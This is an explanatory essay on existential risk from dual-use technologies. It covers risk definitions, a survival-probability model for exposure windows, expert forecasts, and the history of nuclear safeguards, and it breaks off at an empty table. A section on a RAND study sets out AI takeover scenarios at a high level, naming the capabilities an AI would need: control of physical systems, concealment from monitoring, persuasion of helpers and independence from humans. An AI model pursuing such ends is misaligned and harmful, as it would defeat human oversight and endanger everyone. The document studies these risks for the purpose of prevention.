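# Existential risk from advanced technologies and the case for having safeguards in place before capabilities

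## What existential risk is and why the order of events matters

An existential risk is one whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Only dangers that are both global and terminal count as existential. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons would be global, but humanity could eventually recover, so it is not an existential risk. Harm of that size is usually called a global catastrophe.

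Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided existential risks into four classes. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but stagnate permanently, for instance by never rebuilding after a collapse. It might reach very advanced technology but use it so badly that most of the possible value is never realized. Or it might reach that stage with good prospects and later lose them. Bostrom concedes that calling a technologically advanced future a failure requires a value judgement, so the concept of existential risk is partly moral. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, avoid this difficulty by considering only extinction, which is fairly concrete and which nearly everyone agrees is worth preventing.

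To explain why extinction differs from a disaster that kills almost everyone, Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse, because it removes all the history that might have followed. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives are at stake. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar needlessly high and demoted mass suffering that humanity survives. This is a serious objection about moral priorities, but the question of timing requires only that the definition identify failures that leave no chance to try again.

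Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) considers biotechnology inherently dual-use because the knowledge that cures a genetic disease also helps to cause one. Well-intentioned research can also produce dangerous results. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers, looking for a contraceptive virus to control mice, made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published their work in the open literature.

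Such a technology can cause harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. In an accident, nobody intends the harm; Sotos cites a laboratory-preserved organism that caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s. Misuse is deliberate. In a loss of control, an autonomous system pursues ends its makers did not choose, and they can no longer stop it, as in Bostrom's case of a superintelligence (a machine far beyond human intellect) with badly specified goals. These categories overlap in practice. For example, states build nuclear arsenals on purpose, but keeping them on hair-trigger alert creates a risk of accidental war. The distinction still matters for choosing safeguards, because a background check that stops a terrorist does not prevent a careful scientist's mistake.

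### The argument in four premises

The case for having safeguards first runs as follows.

1. Some technologies could cause harm from which humanity could not recover.
2. Such technologies become cheaper and reach more people.
3. Nobody can learn from a first failure of this kind.
4. Defences take years to invent, build and deploy.

Therefore safeguards must be working before the capability spreads.

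Bostrom reached this conclusion in 2002 for molecular nanotechnology, a then-hypothetical way to build machines atom by atom. He wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities became available to "many independent powers". Some of the premises are more secure than others, and each has to be judged on different evidence.

Unrecoverable harm is a risk, in Bostrom's sense, whenever people cannot rule it out on the evidence they have. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but at the time it was a real risk to anyone deciding whether to proceed. A huge death toll is not enough to make harm unrecoverable, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must also explain why the survivors would not rebuild. The main cases to examine are nuclear arsenals and engineered pathogens. Existing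 estimates of the probability of such harm rely heavily on subjective judgement.

The evidence that dangerous technologies become cheaper and more widespread is mixed. Nuclear weapons have not followed this pattern, since weapons-grade material has stayed rare and expensive. Bomb designs are comparatively well known, but an attacker also needs the weapon itself and a way to deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos put the number of people able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He had no direct count for biotechnology, so he used scientific papers indexed under "genetic techniques" as a proxy. About 1.56 million distinct author names appeared on such papers between 2008 and 2015, almost 180,000 of them on five or more. These figures indicate how widely the general skill has spread, but not how many people could build a weapon,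 and Sotos grants that far fewer actually engineer artificial organisms. Malicious software does fit the pattern, because copying it costs almost nothing. The pattern seems to be a tendency of technologies that consist mostly of information and common materials, and it needs to be checked for each technology.

The third premise is that trial and error can't be used to manage existential risks. People learned to manage car accidents, poisonous foods, industrial disasters and influenza by seeing what happened, limiting the damage and doing better the next time. Bostrom argues that this method requires survivors and another chance. An unrecoverable failure leaves neither, so the precautions have to be good enough at the first attempt.

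One objection to this premise is that smaller versions of a danger often come first. Bostrom himself notes that small meteor impacts help to estimate the chance of one that could wipe out humanity. Health authorities could likewise learn a good deal from an outbreak that kills thousands about one that might kill billions. The premise is therefore strongest where the first serious failure could be an existential catastrophe, with no smaller failure beforehand to give warning. The history of Internet malware is relevant to cases where smaller failures do come first, since defenders have failed many times and have always survived to study the failure.

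Defence is slow partly because it takes many steps. Sotos writes that if an engineered pathogen is released and nobody has vaccinated the population in advance, defenders must detect the attack, identify the agent, then develop, test and manufacture a remedy (perhaps in billions of doses), distribute it and administer it, all before the disease takes hold. Software repairs can also be delayed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes critical infrastructure that runs for years, sometimes decades, without available repairs, because the system cannot stop, the developer has gone out of business or other equipment depends on the old version. Official procedures can add to the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a key US meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which took place almost a month after the trial results came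 out. One possible reason was a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The software flaws that AI systems found in 2026 offer a more recent measure of how quickly defenders can move.

Defence against new AI capabilities can be slow and still adequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point by comparing τ_AI, the typical interval between important new AI capabilities reaching deployment, with τ_response, the time it takes to assess each one and respond adequately. If τ_AI < τ_response, new capabilities arrive faster than responses, but existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay deployment until further controls are available. The gap between capability and control is certain to widen only if capability grows faster than control on a common scale, and it is far from clear how to construct one.

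Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion concerns when a capability spreads, which may be well after its invention, so it does not settle exactly when preparations must start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security measures respond to demonstrated capabilities without waiting for wide deployment, but acknowledges that practical obstacles may keep a demonstrated capability from helping attackers much. Because research programmes take years, the means of responding must exist before a capability is demonstrated.

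The premises also omit the downsides of precaution. Delaying a dual-use technology delays its cures as well as its dangers. Bostrom, who himself argues for reducing existential risk, warns that alarm about speculative risks can serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or curbs on civil liberties, and that the net result could be more existential risk. So the argument gives a strong reason to prepare early, but it does not show that every proposed precaution is worth having.

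### The window of exposure

The window of exposure is the time between a harmful capability becoming usable and a safeguard protecting most of those at risk. Bostrom wrote in 2002 of a "period of vulnerability". Suppose a laboratory discloses a dangerous capability today, outsiders can reproduce it in three years, and a defence needs five years to reach most people. Leaving aside misuse by the laboratory itself, the window lasts two years. If the defence needs only two years, there is no window. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI companies, that how well society can protect itself depends on the time between a company disclosing a catastrophic capability to governments and malicious or irresponsible actors obtaining it.

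How dangerous a window is depends on how many actors can do harm while it is open. Sotos supplies the simplest model. Let n actors have the means, let each have a yearly probability p of catastrophic use, whether on purpose or by mistake, and let the window last L years. One actor gets through one year without catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Humanity gets through the window only if every actor does so every year, which makes nL separate chances for something to go wrong. The probability of survival is therefore (1 − p)^(nL), and the risk is

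1 − (1 − p)^(nL).

The table works this out for p = 1 in 100,000. It is an illustration only; nobody has measured p.

| Actors (n) | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 1% | about 9.5% |
| 100,000 | about 63% | over 99.99% |

The risk depends on the product of n and L, so having ten times as many actors adds as much risk as a window ten times as long. With 1,000 actors, a defence that arrives after one year instead of ten cuts the risk from 9.5% to 1%. With 100,000 actors, the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50% within a single year, which is the arithmetical reason for wanting the safeguard in place before the capability spreads. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) expresses the same relation as a median time to disaster: 231 years if 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation,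 and 23 years if 30,000 people do.

The formula assumes that the actors are independent, that p and n are constant, and that the first use always succeeds and is always final. Growth in n shortens survival. In Sotos's calculation, the median survival time falls from 600 years to about 190 if the number of actors grows by 1% a year. Differences between actors matter little, since a person three times as dangerous as the rest can be counted as three people. The exception is someone who acquires the capability in order to use it, because that person's p is close to 1 and the average for everyone else hardly matters.

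Independence is the weaker assumption. Sotos argues that any spread of p around its average lowers the chance of survival. This is true when p varies between actors, but not when all actors share the same p and its value is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero for everybody or 1 in 50,000 for everybody. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the one-year risk from 100,000 actors is now about 43%, not 63%. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. It is safer to conclude that more actors and longer windows mean more risk, so long as p is above zero.

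### Four kinds of safeguard

Safeguards can act at different points between a capability and the harm it might do:

- **Restricting access** keeps the means away from people who might misuse them. A pharmacy does this when it hands over certain drugs only on prescription.
- **Detecting misuse** catches an attempt in time to intervene, as when a bank notices an odd card payment and rings the customer.
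- **Blocking harm** makes the attempt fail or limits what it can do. A circuit breaker cuts the current before the wiring overheats.
- **Recovering from harm** repairs the damage afterwards, as when someone restores lost files from a backup.

Restricting access lowers n only by excluding people who have no other source. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this for AI systems whose developers might publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. If well-resourced actors can find a substitute and poorly resourced ones cannot, withholding the weights mainly delays the poorly resourced, including defenders. Whether that is good or bad depends on how effectively each group would use the capability to cause harm or prevent it. Bostrom doubts that bans can ever be fully effective for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories, and with a self-replicating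 weapon, one breach may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Detection effectively lowers p by making an attempt less likely to succeed, provided somebody can act on the alarm in time. Blocking lowers n, because Sotos counts only actors whose weapon would get past the available defences, and deploying a defence reduces that number. How far it can fall depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much defenders must spend to offset a given amount of spending by attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technologies widely where defence has the advantage and restricting them where offence has it and the harm would be catastrophic. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the acceptable level of capability depend on the society that receives it, so the same AI model may exceed the risk threshold in a poorly prepared society but not in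 a well-prepared one.

The formula treats the first catastrophic use as the end, so it leaves out recovery. Stored food or surviving seed stocks might still stop a global catastrophe from turning into a permanent collapse, though no recovery plan can help once harm is unrecoverable. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to help society absorb shocks and recover from them are so far uneven and largely untested.

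## How likely technology is to end humanity: estimates, scenarios and doubts

The best-known estimates of how likely unrecoverable harm is come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 6. His main estimates by source were:

| Source of risk | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
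| All natural risks combined | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with human interests | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | about 1 in 50 |

Ord could check the natural risks against a long record, because humans have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1% chance of ending the species in any given century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century it would be about 14%, and with 1 in 10,000 about 82%. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against a high natural risk, but it doesn't distinguish very well between the lower values. According to 80,000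 Hours' *#72*, a podcast interview with Ord, supervolcanoes are about 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to threaten civilisation in the next century.

Human-made risks have no long track record. The Industrial Revolution began less than three centuries ago, and nuclear weapons are less than a century old. Ord had to judge these risks from the science and from how a disaster might unfold, so his figures express how strongly he believes in each outcome. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caution that the figures should "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

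On these figures, human activity is more than a thousand times as dangerous to humanity as nature is. Most of that ratio comes from AI, engineered pandemics and the two miscellaneous categories. Without them, the human-made total drops to about 3 in 1,000, which is still some 30 times the natural risk. Ord's claim that human-made risk is greater than natural risk looks fairly safe, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The 1 in 6 estimate also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction, though the title of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article questioning the figure, mentions only extinction.

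### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord was one person judging several fields. Researchers organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, to find out what a larger group believed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts among the participants 80 experts on the risks and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in forecasting short-run questions such as foreign elections.

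In *#200*, another podcast episode (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, described how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the last each team studied the others' forecasts. Participants had to write down their reasons at every stage, producing over five million words in total, and could win prize money for persuading others.

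The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The table shows the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. In the rows about a single human-made risk, the experts are people who study that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
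| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and other non-human causes, where the past gives some idea of the frequency. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not simply exaggerate every danger. The groups also differed less, in relative terms, about catastrophe than about extinction. But there is no agreed ranking of the human-made dangers. The superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord had rated existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about thirty times as likely as from nuclear war. Some of this difference may come from asking about different outcomes, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

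The organisers had hoped that combining knowledge with forecasting skill would produce a consensus. It did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observed, and few people changed their minds. Some of the reasons were practical. Participants later complained that they had to argue through comment threads, wait more than a week for feedback and work with team-mates they knew only by anonymous usernames. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

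Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a deeper cause. People forecasting the distant future don't risk the embarrassment of being checked, so they are freer to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence counts against the most worried participants in particular, but it doesn't show that the less worried were right, and the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts either.

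The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on 22 participants from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but hardly converged. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute. They expected that learning the outcome of the most informative one would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

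Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause a disaster within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. A disaster meant either extinction or the loss of at least half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Many of the sceptics therefore expected the danger to arrive later, which leaves more time to build safeguards but does not remove the need for them.

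The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys cover catastrophe more than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel questioned in May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10%, compared with 15% for such a catastrophe from any cause. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules. The same uncertainty weakens the premise that nobody can learn from a first failure. Most forecasters do expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

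The two groups' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have also become closer. In 2022 the experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median years for human-level AI, if it arrives this century, are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel and the definition of powerful AI changed between these forecasts, so comparing them can't show how much individuals changed their minds.

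### What it would take to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI might physically cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. It examined only whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count societal collapse as extinction.

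Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the 12,000 or so nuclear warheads in the world, though the war would be cataclysmic. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

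Pathogens came closer to being able to cause extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and it would have to kill about 99.99995% to leave fewer than 4,000. The team thought that a designer could probably approach that death rate with a combination of pathogens, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

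The team concluded that speeding up ordinary warming would not be enough to end humanity, since people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave all of Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise this production and hide it from international monitoring.

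Every one of these plans would need an AI with four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

Vermeer argues that an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarized the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The team's hypothesis only partly held, though, because two of its three routes remained possible in principle. Vermeer also considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

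The method could understate or overstate the risk. A study of familiar threats can't cover means that nobody has thought of, to which Ord gave a chance of about 1 in 30. The extinction test also leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, which would still be an existential catastrophe. But a physically possible plan may be far from likely, and the study didn't estimate the probability of any plan.

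Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are far more pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, and they argue that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, which would probably end in extinction. They think the field is on course to build it with little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to control them. A superintelligence would presumably have the last three capabilities on Vermeer's list.

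Barnett and Scher disagree with RAND's first requirement, that an AI must have the objective of causing extinction. They think an AI could push humanity aside while pursuing some other goal, and people would die as a result. If they are right, RAND's requirement is too demanding. But their argument depends on two predictions, that somebody will build such a system soon and that its goals will go wrong in this way. The scenarios for pathogens and gases can't show whether either prediction is correct.

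### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Sceptics object that extinction has no base rate, meaning no past frequency from which to estimate its likelihood. The tournament lends this some support, since experts and superforecasters agreed about non-human causes, which have such a record, but disagreed about AI and nuclear war. Mathematical models don't solve the problem. The model by Sotos, in which the first attack ends civilisation, gives a median survival of decades to centuries. He also describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Extinction in that model means that fewer than 4,000 people remain, and the mean time to reach it was 8,000 years. The two models make very different assumptions about what one attack can do, and there was no observed rate of such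 attacks to base either on.

How the question is asked also greatly affects the estimates. When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public, the public's estimates of extinction risk were a million times lower if the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, rather than percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the organisers had not tested this. The sample of experts is another reason for caution, because about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

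A good record on short-run questions might be a reason to trust someone's long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had an answer by 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The less worried participants had tended to expect progress to slow, so this weakens one reason for low estimates of AI risk.

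Over all 38 questions, the worried participants were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Most importantly, their short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complains more broadly that nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

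Karger defends such numbers on the grounds that people who argue about policy already assume these risks are large or small, usually without saying how large, and a stated probability at least makes the disagreement visible. That seems right, but a median of 1% or 6% summarises opinion and should not be treated as a measurement. The lack of a base rate does not justify a figure of zero either. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but remains possible, and notes that some past natural cataclysms might have wiped out humans had they happened today.

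In an essay of October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about extinction but alarmed about lesser disasters. They agree with many AI safety advocates that society spends far too little on defence against catastrophes such as pandemics, and they think computer security is in an even worse state. They think cascading failures could take down essentially the whole Internet for an extended period. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that swarms of AI agents might take over the Internet, which they find somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They accept calculations of expected harm for dangers whose causes are well understood, such as pandemics, but not for existential risk from AI. They see AI as amplifying dangers that society already faces.

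They believe that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that such warnings get in the way of more practical safety work. Their example is Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who resigned and predicted an existential disaster. In 2026 he received far more publicity than the real attacks by swarms of AI agents that summer. They grant that there was an ordinary reason for this, since the attacks had done no known harm to the general public. They may well be right about attention, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, because a true warning can also distract people from other problems.

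### Large stakes and small probabilities

Advocates of reducing existential risk often reply that the stakes are high enough to justify action even if the probability is low. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Counting future generations makes the figure much larger. Bostrom estimates at least 10^16 future lives, so reducing the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 100 million lives in expectation (10^-8 × 10^16). Cutting the estimated risk to a tenth would therefore do little to weaken their case for action.

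But this reasoning applies to any probability, however small. With 10^16 lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction counts the same as 10,000 certain deaths, and almost anyone can invent a story with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Nobody can tell such a probability from one a thousand times smaller. The arithmetic can also support opposite policies, because halting a technology might prevent one extinction or delay the invention that would have prevented another. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

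This rejoinder is much weaker against a probability of 1%, which is high enough to matter even if only people alive now count. So the dispute is again about whether the 1% is believable, and the evidence on that is thin. Vermeer thinks the figure is too uncertain to justify shutting down AI development, given how much people value the likely benefits.

The likelihood of extinction matters more for some safeguards than for others. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. These would also help against smaller, more likely disasters, so they are worth having on almost any estimate of extinction risk. Barnett and Scher want an international halt to advanced AI, which could last for decades and would postpone large benefits, so the case for it depends far more on how likely extinction is.

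## Nuclear weapons: the capability came first and most safeguards followed

The people who built the atomic bomb did check one existential risk in advance. In the summer of 1942, physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss weapon designs. Edward Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would heat the surrounding air far beyond any temperature previously reached on Earth. At high enough temperatures, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy made nitrogen in the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller had a similar worry about the hydrogen in water.

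Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium work in Chicago. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that ignition was very unlikely. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, further calculations soon convinced Teller himself that ignition was impossible, and had seemed possible only because he had started from very conservative assumptions. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke (2024) argue in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition before the first test.

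### The ignition calculation

The reasoning is best known from a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the test. The wartime calculations may have differed in detail. The report compares two rates. Fusion produces energy in the heated air, and radiation carries energy away. The reaction can spread only if production exceeds loss, so the three physicists calculated a "safety factor":

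safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Any value above 1 means that the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely, and in the harsher version of the calculation they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse in practically every collision. The energy loss in the comparison occurs because hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it as x-rays. Air is transparent to these x-rays, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer of air.

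At lower temperatures the energy losses were thousands of times greater than the energy production. This ratio, the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 above a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. That is uncomfortably small, but a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of that temperature, and this gap provided most of the reassurance. Reaching the dangerous temperature in a large enough volume of air would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that size a further kind of radiation loss would have widened the margin again.

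Bethe (2020), republished posthumously by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives a simpler argument. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and the material around an atomic bomb is much cooler, so nuclear reactions must be rarer in that material than in stars.

The report left open the possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the relevant reactions, though for security reasons the experimenters were not told why the data were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The measurements supported the report's conclusion, but they came years after the test, too late to have been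 grounds for cancelling it.

### How safe is safe enough?

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly less. Bethe rejected the claim when someone repeated it in the 1970s. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his answer that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

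In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced Compton's figure of three in a million, and LA-602 contains nothing like it. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up on the spot. But Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he regarded three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk. In a world of some 2.3 billion people, that limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that a risk of extinction would have to be below about 10^-15 a year to match the standards governments already apply to radiation hazards, even if future generations are given no weight. He wants people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on such limits before anyone proposes it.

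Bethe was right about the physics, but the physicists could have made a mistake. Ord credits the team with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests a second group could have analysed the problem independently, while a "red team" looked for the strongest reasons to stop.

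His evidence that such a mistake was possible is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos expected this hydrogen bomb to yield about 5 megatons, the equivalent of 5 million tons of TNT, but it yielded three times as much. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other. The unexpectedly large yield greatly enlarged the area that received radioactive fallout. The scientists had spent longer on this calculation than on the ignition problem, and they knew more about fusion by then.

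The comparison with Bravo is a fair warning about overlooked reactions, but it casts less doubt on the ignition result. The Bravo team was trying to predict a yield, whereas LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger to see whether ignition could still be ruled out. A threefold error would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but not a ten-thousandfold gap in temperature.

### How long each safeguard took

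The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Estimates of its yield range from about 18,000 to 21,000 tons of TNT, and *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) notes that the accepted figure has changed several times. Three weeks after the test, on 6 August, an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima.

Before anyone had a bomb, some scientists tried to restrict the knowledge needed to build one. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret. French physicists published anyway, but Enrico Fermi withheld his results on graphite, a material that can help sustain a reactor's chain reaction. German scientists mismeasured graphite and came to depend on heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only source of it. Ord thinks Szilard's push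 for secrecy probably contributed to the German reliance on heavy water, though he notes that the Germans also missed accurate Soviet measurements published in a prominent journal. Soviet spies later obtained the most advanced American secrets. Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner to avoid an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill blocked the plan.

The first official proposals for international control came in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a committee wrote for the US State Department, recommended an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. A country that seized a plant would reveal its intentions well before it had a bomb. In June the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations, which added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council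 could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. Neither side would give way on the order of these steps, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union might have refused a more generous offer too, since it was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

Permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code, came much later. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, sometimes with little more than an American sentry to stop an ally from using them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link.

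The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and the treaty is probably part of the reason there are not more, along with American security guarantees and the cost of the weapons.

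| Safeguard | Year | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
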